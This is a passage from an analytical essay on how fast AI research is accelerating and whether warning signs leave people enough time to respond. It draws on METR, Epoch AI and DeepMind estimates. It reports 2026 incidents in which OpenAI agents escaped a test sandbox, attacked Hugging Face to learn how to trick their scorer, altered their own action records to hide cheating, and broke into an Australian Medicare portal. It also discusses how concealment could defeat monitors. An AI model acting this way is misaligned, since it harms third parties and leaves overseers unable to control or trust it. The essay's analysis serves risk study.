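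### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the speedup is a little under or a little over 2 matters because Anthropic uses a twofold acceleration as an early warning threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

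The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

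METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, judging from the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

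It is unclear whether the pace has doubled, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side of 2. The answer also depends on which measure is used, and a company could report any of three as its acceleration. METR's central guess is that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace, AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the multiplier on software research was about 2.1.

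### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if the pace of AI research clearly doubled, that would not mean it had begun to accelerate on its own, because a company can double its pace by hiring more people, buying more chips and giving everyone better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if better AI alone could keep progress accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, productivity would rise 2.4-fold over ten points, compared with the fourfold rise required.

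A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. The best scores have been rising by about 15 points a year. If half of that comes from software, a yearly tripling of software efficiency yields about 7.5 points, so each point takes about 16% more efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' data imply an r of about 1, which means research productivity has to rise by the same 16% for each point to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

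Feedback below the threshold can still greatly reduce how much progress slows down. If λ and β are both 1, a fixed staff without AI takes twice as long to achieve each doubling of software efficiency as the one before. With gains of 9% per point, when the threshold is 15%, each doubling takes only about 30% longer than the last.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) thinks the feedback is much weaker. He cites the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas 15% is less than twice 9%. Such different results from the same model suggest that its input data matter more than its equations. Naam emphasises that the resources needed to maintain the pace have grown quickly, and he takes OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as a sign that better models add little to real research. He also accepts that forecasters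 have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

Naam argued in September that progress was not accelerating. METR has since reported on Anthropic's unreleased models, so his claim now needs revision for at least one company. His evidence about messy research tasks is harder to dismiss, because METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks.

But if better AI is needed just to maintain the pace, as Naam suggests, a steady pace does not show that AI contributes little. If new ideas become twice as hard to find and AI doubles what researchers get done, progress continues at the old rate even though the multiplier is 2. The calculation from METR's figures may understate the multiplier because it assumes that progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before.

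Cunningham and colleagues also expect their 9% figure to be out of date soon, because the gain per point has recently been increasing. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it learned more.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

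Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish to make such estimates more reliable. The most important is how quickly the companies' algorithms are becoming more efficient. If efficiency used to triple each year and now rises sixfold, software is improving about 1.6 times as fast, and a ninefold rise would mean the pace had doubled. With this data, researchers could measure software progress directly instead of inferring it from benchmark scores, which also reflect computing power.

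They also ask how companies divide their research spending between people, data, chips for experiments and chips for running AI. With these figures, outsiders could estimate how much of a speedup came from hiring or from running more experiments. Third, they ask for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produced. A simple count of advances could mislead, because it treats a small saving the same as a new method that made later models much better.

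Some of this information already exists. Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency, computing power used for training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also had records attributing progress to particular employees. In November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks. Yearly totals might be enough to estimate the multiplier much better, and they would reveal less to competitors than describing the methods behind the gains.

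Companies would still have to estimate what their researchers could have done without AI. They could randomly assign some teams to work without it for a few weeks, following METR's suggestion of short, intensive experiments. People who did not know which teams had used AI could then judge the results. This would be expensive and unpopular, and it would miss any benefit that takes longer to appear. A team might finish its experiments much sooner with AI, but nobody would know whether its ideas improved the next large model until a months-long training run ended.

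## What smooth past trends can and cannot show

AI capabilities have improved fairly smoothly for years, and many people expect the next few years to look much the same. Their argument has three steps:

1. Capability has risen smoothly from year to year.
2. The causes of that smooth rise will persist.
3. Future change will therefore be gradual enough for people to follow.

The first step is about progress over calendar time, while the second is about the inputs that cause it, such as staff and chips. Those inputs have grown steadily so far, but automation could change how they grow.

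### The public record

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, is the best-known public trend. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, but every four months since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold each year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster rate.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in the same year. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also describes the rise since September 2024 as a straight line of 14 points a year, so someone who looks only at the later years would see steady progress and miss that the pace had nearly doubled.

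Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI did very little AI research in early 2024, so automation probably wasn't the main cause of this break in the calendar trend. The break weakens the first step of the argument, but it is also a reason not to treat every acceleration as the start of an intelligence explosion.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions against later models, then added another data point and repeated the test. It found an acceleration in three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well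 on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress may have been slower in areas where answers are harder to check.

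### Problems with the yardstick

Whether a trend looks smooth depends partly on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement in ability than raising it tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate throughout, the underlying ability would have improved faster in the later part.

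The estimated growth rate is also less robust than the estimates for individual models. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the old margins of error. Yet *METR Time Horizons* reports that the update implied growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

Measurements of the time horizon also have a ceiling. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, values above 16 hours were unreliable in May 2026 with the tasks METR had. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how it would do on longer tasks it hasn't been given. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. Tests that stop at 16 hours can't show whether this would take over 13 months, with the horizon doubling every four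 months, or less than seven, with it doubling every two.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The public record is therefore becoming less reliable just as AI starts to contribute more to research.

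### What kept the trend steady

A steady trend over time can come from a steady relationship with another quantity that is itself growing steadily. Suppose capability rises by 10 points whenever effective compute grows tenfold, and effective compute grows tenfold every year. Capability then rises by 10 points a year. If effective compute starts to grow a hundredfold a year, capability rises by 20 points a year, even though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points.

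Something like this probably explains much of the past trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety planning, cites estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about eleven each year. Shah and colleagues think both trends could plausibly continue until 2030, although fourfold annual growth is faster than the peak growth rates of mobile phones or solar power.

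Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's trend if computing power grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. If computing power for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then in the long run

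g_H = γ · (1 + r) · g_C

Here g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of computing power, and r is the returns to research. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

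They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. A calendar trend can therefore overestimate AI progress as well as underestimate it.

The model can't show what automation would do, because it assumes that experiments are limited by chips and never by labour. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers:

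g_H = γ · [(1 + r(1 − α)) · g_C + rα · g_L]

Here g_L is the growth rate of research labour, and α is its weight relative to computing power. As an illustration, suppose r is 1, α is one half, and labour and computing power both triple each year. If automated researchers then make labour grow 27-fold a year, which is three times the old growth rate, the horizon grows 1.5 times as fast, and a doubling time of four months falls to 2.7 months. Even if the growth rate of computing power halves at the same time, the horizon grows slightly faster than it did before automation.

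When labour and computing power grow at similar rates, both equations fit the same historical trend. The two did grow together, so the record can't show which mattered more. Automation would make their growth rates diverge, because companies have to recruit people but can copy AI systems as fast as their chips and software allow.

Some sources of growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the recent pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. A company that uses 1% of its training compute this way can raise the amount a hundredfold within its existing compute budget. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

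### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety planning relies on what Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", a more careful claim than the three-step argument. They assume that general AI capabilities will increase fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They decline to make "any such assumption on the rate of AI progress with respect to calendar time".

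They even think there is a significant chance that automating AI research will cause a large jump in capability when progress is measured in calendar time. Their assumption would still hold, because the jump would come from a sudden increase in research effort. A drastic enough acceleration would count against the assumption only if capability accelerated relative to the inputs.

The assumption allows for surprises if they are small, rare and narrow. Small means that a model does not go from failing a task completely to doing it reliably in one step. Rare means that surprises are infrequent enough to handle with reasonable effort, and narrow means that a sudden gain affects one ability instead of all of them. A model that suddenly becomes good at one part of a dangerous plan may still fail at the rest.

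Shah and colleagues argue that continuous progress justifies preparing for the abilities they can foresee over the next few increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. It also lets them test their safety methods on each new model and correct mistakes as they go. They can extrapolate trends to decide when protections should be ready, for example to improve misuse detection before models get better at cyberattacks. None of this implies that the next few increases in scale will take years.

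Shah and colleagues' best evidence concerns computing power. In one study they cite, researchers predicted average error rates across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. In another, predictions of broad benchmark scores were off by up to 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to scoring over 90% in one step. Two of these involved roughly a tenfold increase in training compute.

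Some apparent jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a ten-word answer counts as correct only if every word is right. If the chance of getting each word right rises from 80% to 99%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 11% to 90%. With partial credit, the improvement would look much smoother. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is only partly reassuring, because people usually care whether the whole answer works.

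They also mention a jump in abilities that scaling studies could miss. If someone outside a company found a much better way to use a released model, many users could gain those abilities at once, without any new training run or safety test.

There is much less evidence on research effort. Researchers can train a series of models with increasing amounts of computing power and plot the results, but nobody has run a laboratory with a hundred times the research effort to see whether capability still rises smoothly. Shah and colleagues rely here on a general argument. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many parts, and a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for each other, their ups and downs tend to average out.

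### Jumps measured in years

To support this argument, Shah and colleagues cite research on sudden progress in other technologies. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. If a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years.

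Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy per weight. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. Neither of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

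These jumps are measured in calendar time, whereas DeepMind's assumption is about inputs. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Manhattan Project cost about 23 billion dollars at 2018 prices, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. Part of the seven-thousand-year jump may therefore reflect a jump in spending, though the discovery of nuclear fission mattered too. Measuring progress against money or researchers instead might reveal fewer jumps, which would support DeepMind's assumption, but progress would still have been just as sudden in calendar time.

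The ten-year threshold also makes the study a poor guide to whether people could keep up with AI. Nine years of progress in a single day would not count as a jump. In the earlier example, where the progress multiplier rises to 8, a laboratory that released a model every two months would gain at most 16 months of progress, at the original pace, with each release. AI Impacts' method would therefore find no ten-year jump, even though the laboratory did ten years of research in three.

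Changes in the growth rate are more relevant to automation. Grace found a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance is often followed by further fast progress.

The study also shows how much the number of jumps depends on the curve people expect. Two measures of the size of British warships had a combined 17 jumps of at least ten years when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbola. The hyperbola predicted infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but Grace's impression is that little happened for a while afterwards. A smooth accelerating curve can fit past data very well and still stop holding before the extreme growth it predicts.

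### Why early data cannot settle the matter

More data would eventually show whether AI research was accelerating, but the early part of an accelerating curve looks much like a straight line. The table compares the two earlier examples with a laboratory whose multiplier stays at 1. In the earlier examples, the multiplier starts at 1 and either doubles or rises by 1 with every two effective years of research.

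| Calendar months | Effective years at a constant multiplier | Effective years if the multiplier doubles | Effective years if the multiplier rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 2.23 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| 30 | 2.50 | 5.81 | 4.98 |

If each effective year adds 14 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the doubling laboratory is only 0.7 points ahead of the constant one after six months, and 3.2 points ahead after a year. If software supplies half of those points and computing power the rest, the lead after a year is 1.6 points. For comparison, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but there are few record-setting models to average, and a flaw in the benchmarks can affect all of them.

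Outsiders also don't know what the pace would have been without acceleration. They might draw a straight line from the doubling laboratory's starting point to its result after 12 months. During that year, the real curve is never much more than one index point below the line. But extending the line to month 30 gives 3.1 effective years of research, when the laboratory has done 5.8 by then.

The kind of acceleration is even harder to identify. During the first two years, the doubling laboratory and the one whose multiplier rises by 1 differ by at most about a month and a half of research. The second is slightly ahead throughout, although only the first is on a path to infinity. Two years of perfect data might therefore show that research had accelerated but not whether it would explode.

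Public data also arrive late. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled relied partly on unreleased models. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Public data can also overstate progress if, as Naam argues, benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

### The case for extrapolating

Trend extrapolation still has some value. The alternative is often expert judgment, which has a poor record in this field. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, in which the experts contradicted each other and their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. METR's trend, by comparison, has continued for more than six years through large changes in how companies build models. A forecaster can use it without knowing which idea will produce the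 next improvement.

Extrapolation can also be useful when the rate is uncertain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI will complete month-long programming tasks by the end of 2027 at the recent rate, or by the end of 2029 at the older one. That two-year range is wide, but narrow enough to plan around. The post advises against extrapolating much further, because AI would by then be doing a significant part of AI research. That limit is sensible, though it may be too late if automating shorter tasks already speeds up research considerably.

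Beyond that point, it is safer to forecast progress per unit of research input than per year. A forecaster can estimate how much effective compute or research a capability requires, and separately estimate how fast those inputs will grow. If a capability is 28 index points away and each effective year adds 14, it is two effective years away. That is 24 calendar months at a multiplier of 1, about 17 if the multiplier rises from 1 to 2 on the way, and 3 at a multiplier of 8. New evidence about the multiplier changes the forecast date but not the estimate of how much research is left.

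This approach works only if forecasters measure the inputs independently of progress. If they calculate effective research time from progress, progress per effective year is steady by definition, and no result could prove the forecast wrong. DeepMind's assumption would have the same problem if people explained every jump in capability by inferring a jump in research effort. Testing it requires separate records of staff, chips used for experiments and computing power used by AI researchers.

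The evidence also covers a limited range. Predictions of broad benchmark scores could be off by 20 percentage points after only a tenfold increase in computing power. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so if the same error applies to it, forecasts about a year ahead could be off by that much. At five times the recent pace, forecasts about ten weeks ahead could be equally far off.

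## How long a warning lasts, and how fast people can respond

A warning is usable if its interval in calendar time is longer than the response lag, L. Let E_w stand for the effective research time at which the sign appears and E_d for the effective research time at which the danger arrives. The condition is then

∫ dE/m > L, with the integral running from E_w to E_d

A warning lasts for less calendar time as the progress multiplier m rises. The time needed to respond depends on people and institutions, and it may not shrink at all.

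In the earlier example, where the multiplier doubles with every two effective years, four effective years of research take about 26 calendar months at the start of the ten-year period and about 3.2 months at the end. If people need six months to respond, a sign that comes four effective years before the danger leaves them 20 months to spare at the start of the period, but comes almost three months too late at the end.

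Under this rule, a sign that appears four effective years before the danger gives 26/m months of warning, where m is the multiplier when the sign appears. The warning becomes too short to use once m passes about 4.3, in the 27th month. If a laboratory ran the same safety test throughout, a failure after that point would come too late to be a useful warning, even though the same amount of research would still separate the failure from the danger.

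A small margin may not be enough either, because nobody knows the interval or the lag exactly. Suppose the interval is equally likely to be 4.5, 9 or 18 months, and the lag is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 months. The middle values leave three months to spare, but the response comes too late in three of the nine combinations.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents show how long responses have taken in practice. The first was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an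 improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. Most of the lag came before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders responsible for the security response in July didn't realise that the agents' message board existed or why it mattered.

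On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared software service until it failed. OpenAI's security team closed one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery on 20 July.

Hugging Face was much quicker. With help from an open-weight Chinese model, it ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. But it did not learn whose models were responsible until roughly ten days after the intrusion.

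OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a two-week pause in some of the company's training had already happened when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, so the company took less than a month to act. Immediately after the incident, it had also stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

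The second break-in took longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account based on documents the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

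Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, and the public the following week. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

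The table shows how much research would fit into these lags at two constant multipliers.

| Lag | Calendar time | Research at a multiplier of 2 | Research at a multiplier of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days | 18 days | 7 months |
| First sighting inside OpenAI to the same discovery | about 8 weeks | about 16 weeks | nearly 4 years |
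| Medicare break-in to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 5.5 months | 5.7 years |
| OpenAI's email to the closure of the portal | 5.6 days | 11 days | 4.6 months |

METR's findings imply a multiplier of about 2 for software research at Anthropic in October 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the multiplier would be 25 with a superhuman AI researcher. At 25, even the day and a half when nobody noticed OpenAI's email would contain about five weeks of research.

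The government first learned of the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened, and the portal was closed five days later, so a faster government response could have saved at most five days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the incident, and then at least 29 more to report it.

The lags might be shorter in a real emergency. Services Australia rated this incident as low in impact, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But people could take longer to accept a worrying test result, because it leaves more room for argument than the logs that investigators could check after both break-ins.

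### From sign to remedy

People can't respond until something happens that they could notice, and AI could speed up some later steps of the response far more than others.

The number of incidents depends on how much people use a system. Suppose systems at a certain level of capability cause, on average, one visible incident for every three months of use. If the next level arrives after a year, people can expect about four incidents before then, with only a 2% chance of seeing none. At a multiplier of 8, the same level lasts six weeks, and the expected number of incidents falls to one half. The chance of seeing none rises to 61%, so people would often reach the next level without having had an incident to learn from.

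More use could make up for this. If a laboratory speeds up its research by running ten times as many agents, it may see as many incidents per effective year as before. Both break-ins came from agents OpenAI was running internally, so heavy internal use does produce warnings. But the laboratory's own staff would be the first people able to see them. Customers would have less time with each model, and incidents that appear only in ordinary use would become rarer.

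Detection could become much faster. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check its models' activity during training and testing, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Even at a multiplier of 25, only about a day's worth of research would happen in that hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

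But these are targets, and the half-hour starts only once the monitors have found something. Forlini reports that during the Hugging Face attack, agents altered records of their own actions to hide what they expected the scorer to treat as cheating. More capable agents may be better at concealment. Detection would then become faster for behaviour that monitors recognise but slower for other behaviour.

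In the Hugging Face case, people took longer to accept the warning signs than to detect them. An internal team saw the first signs in late May, and OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The right people did not yet understand what their colleagues had seen. AI systems could help by collecting scattered reports and pointing out what they have in common. But managers would still have to trust the analysis, which is harder when the systems producing it are similar to the ones under suspicion.

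Decisions often have to wait for a scheduled date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American drug regulator, which had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. At a multiplier of 25, about a year of research would take place during the 15 days' notice alone.

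Some decisions would also be worse if people made them faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, which would have shortened it to 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Responding faster may not be an improvement if it leaves people no time to reconsider.

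How fast people can respond depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence in cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI systems, because the work is largely digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Chan and colleagues add that the problem would be worse if AI systems with biological skills arrived before good safeguards against misuse.

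The comparison is useful, but cyber defence is harder than it suggests. An AI system may write a repair in minutes, but an organisation still has to test it and install it without breaking anything else. Making work safe to restart can also take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI stopped risky work at once after the Hugging Face attack, but a month later a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models were still on hold because they had not moved to more secure systems.

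### How much AI help shortens the lag

Google DeepMind argues in its safety planning that if AI speeds up AI research, it should also speed up preparation for the risks, so a warning that is short in calendar time could still allow plenty of safety work. OpenAI likewise expects its models to soon do most of its security work.

How far this goes depends on the part of the lag that AI can't shorten. Let F be the months of the response that always take the same calendar time, and V the months of work that AI speeds up as much as it speeds up research. If the multiplier is constant and the sign comes W effective months before the danger, the warning is usable when

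W/m > F + V/m

which is the same as

m < (W − V)/F

A warning sign might come 12 effective months ahead, while the response takes six months without AI. If AI can't speed up any of the response, the warning is usable only at multipliers below 2. If AI can speed up half of it, the limit rises to 3. If AI can speed up all but one month of it, the limit is 7.

DeepMind's reply is therefore strong for dangers that can be remedied almost entirely through research and programming, but weak for those that need factories, negotiations or votes. It also depends on companies using AI for preparation as readily as for research. The two compete for the same chips, and a company that expects its rivals to use their chips for research has a reason to neglect preparation.

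People can also shorten the lag by doing some of the work before any warning sign appears. If a vaccine factory already exists, nobody has to wait for it to be built, and an official who already has the legal power to stop a dangerous experiment does not have to wait for a new law. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare emergency plans in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

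They also suggest using AI within government to speed up policymaking, and cite research in which an AI system helped groups of people find common ground. This could shorten F. But governments would have to start before the acceleration for it to help much, and those that adopt AI slowly would benefit last.

### The time it takes to make a law

Lawmaking is the clearest example of a response tied to calendar time. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. Some rules for high-risk uses start later.

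The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central forecast for the whole takeoff, from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, is about a year, which is about a fifth of the time Europe took to make this law.

A law could take effect faster than the AI Act, which took five years. The Act is long and covers many uses of AI, legislators deliberately included long transition periods to give companies time to comply, and nobody was treating it as an emergency measure.

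Australia may be faster. In November, about two months after it learned of the Medicare break-in, the government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the bill would arrive more than half a year after the break-in. Parliament would then have to debate it, and the regulator would have to hire staff before it could enforce anything.

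At a multiplier of 2, two years' worth of research happens during one year of lawmaking, and a well-drafted law might still accommodate that much change. At a multiplier of 25, a law written in response to a particular incident would take effect when AI systems were very different from those at the time of the incident. A law that sets up an institution and gives it powers to act would stay useful longer than one that lists specific capabilities or techniques.

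### Different ways to measure takeoff speed

Writers disagree about takeoff speed partly because they measure it against different things. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by calendar time and by what people could do in that time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for political processes to adapt. A moderate one lasts months or years, which allows some response but little time to build new institutions. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, which gives people hardly any chance to deliberate.

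Bostrom's categories usefully include the response lag in their definitions. Most of the forecasts discussed so far would count as moderate, but so would warnings of three months and of five years. OpenAI's 83 days and the AI Act's five years both fall within the moderate range, so the label doesn't show whether a particular institution would have time to act. For example, a takeoff of eighteen months could leave enough time for a security team to respond but too little for a parliament.

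In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth at many times the usual rate would be a public warning that would be hard for any government to miss.

Christiano expected such a warning because AI systems somewhat less capable than the most transformative ones would already be valuable and widely used. That argument is weaker if companies keep their best systems for their own research. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A software intelligence explosion could start and finish inside a few companies before the wider economy had grown much. Even a four-year doubling of economic output that began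 the day Europe's AI law was proposed would have ended before Europe could enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To compare this pace with that of human thought, it imagines the past century with the same technology arriving on the same dates, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development.

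The thought experiment is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people get no help from the new technology. But it does show why a speed-up causes problems only when it is uneven. If every process ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in a tenth of the time. On this point, the paper and DeepMind differ mainly over how much of society's response consists of processes that don't speed up.

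The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the most relaxed view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will affect the world mainly through adoption, which takes decades because people, companies and institutions change slowly. A laboratory might develop a powerful ability very quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories would take much longer to rely on it.

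Their argument adds a term to the condition for a usable warning. If harm arrives only after an adoption lag D, the warning is usable when

∫ dE/m + D > L

and because D is calendar time, it does not shrink when research speeds up. If D is longer than L, people have time to respond at any multiplier. This is a good reason to expect more warning of mass unemployment, for instance, than forecasts of AI research alone would suggest.

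For the 2026 break-ins, D was zero. The agents didn't need customers or an organisation to adopt them, because they had access to computers and found their own way to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was limited and that Hugging Face, an ordinary company with ordinary defences and some AI help, stopped the attack within two days. The incidents show that some risks can arrive without the long delay the argument relies on, though not that society can't cope with them.

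Other risks fall in between. An attacker without access to a company's internal models has to wait for an equally good open model. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for hacking, outsiders could have had abilities like those in the July attack by about November. A company that waits 83 days to tell other organisations what its models can do would use up about two-thirds of those four months.

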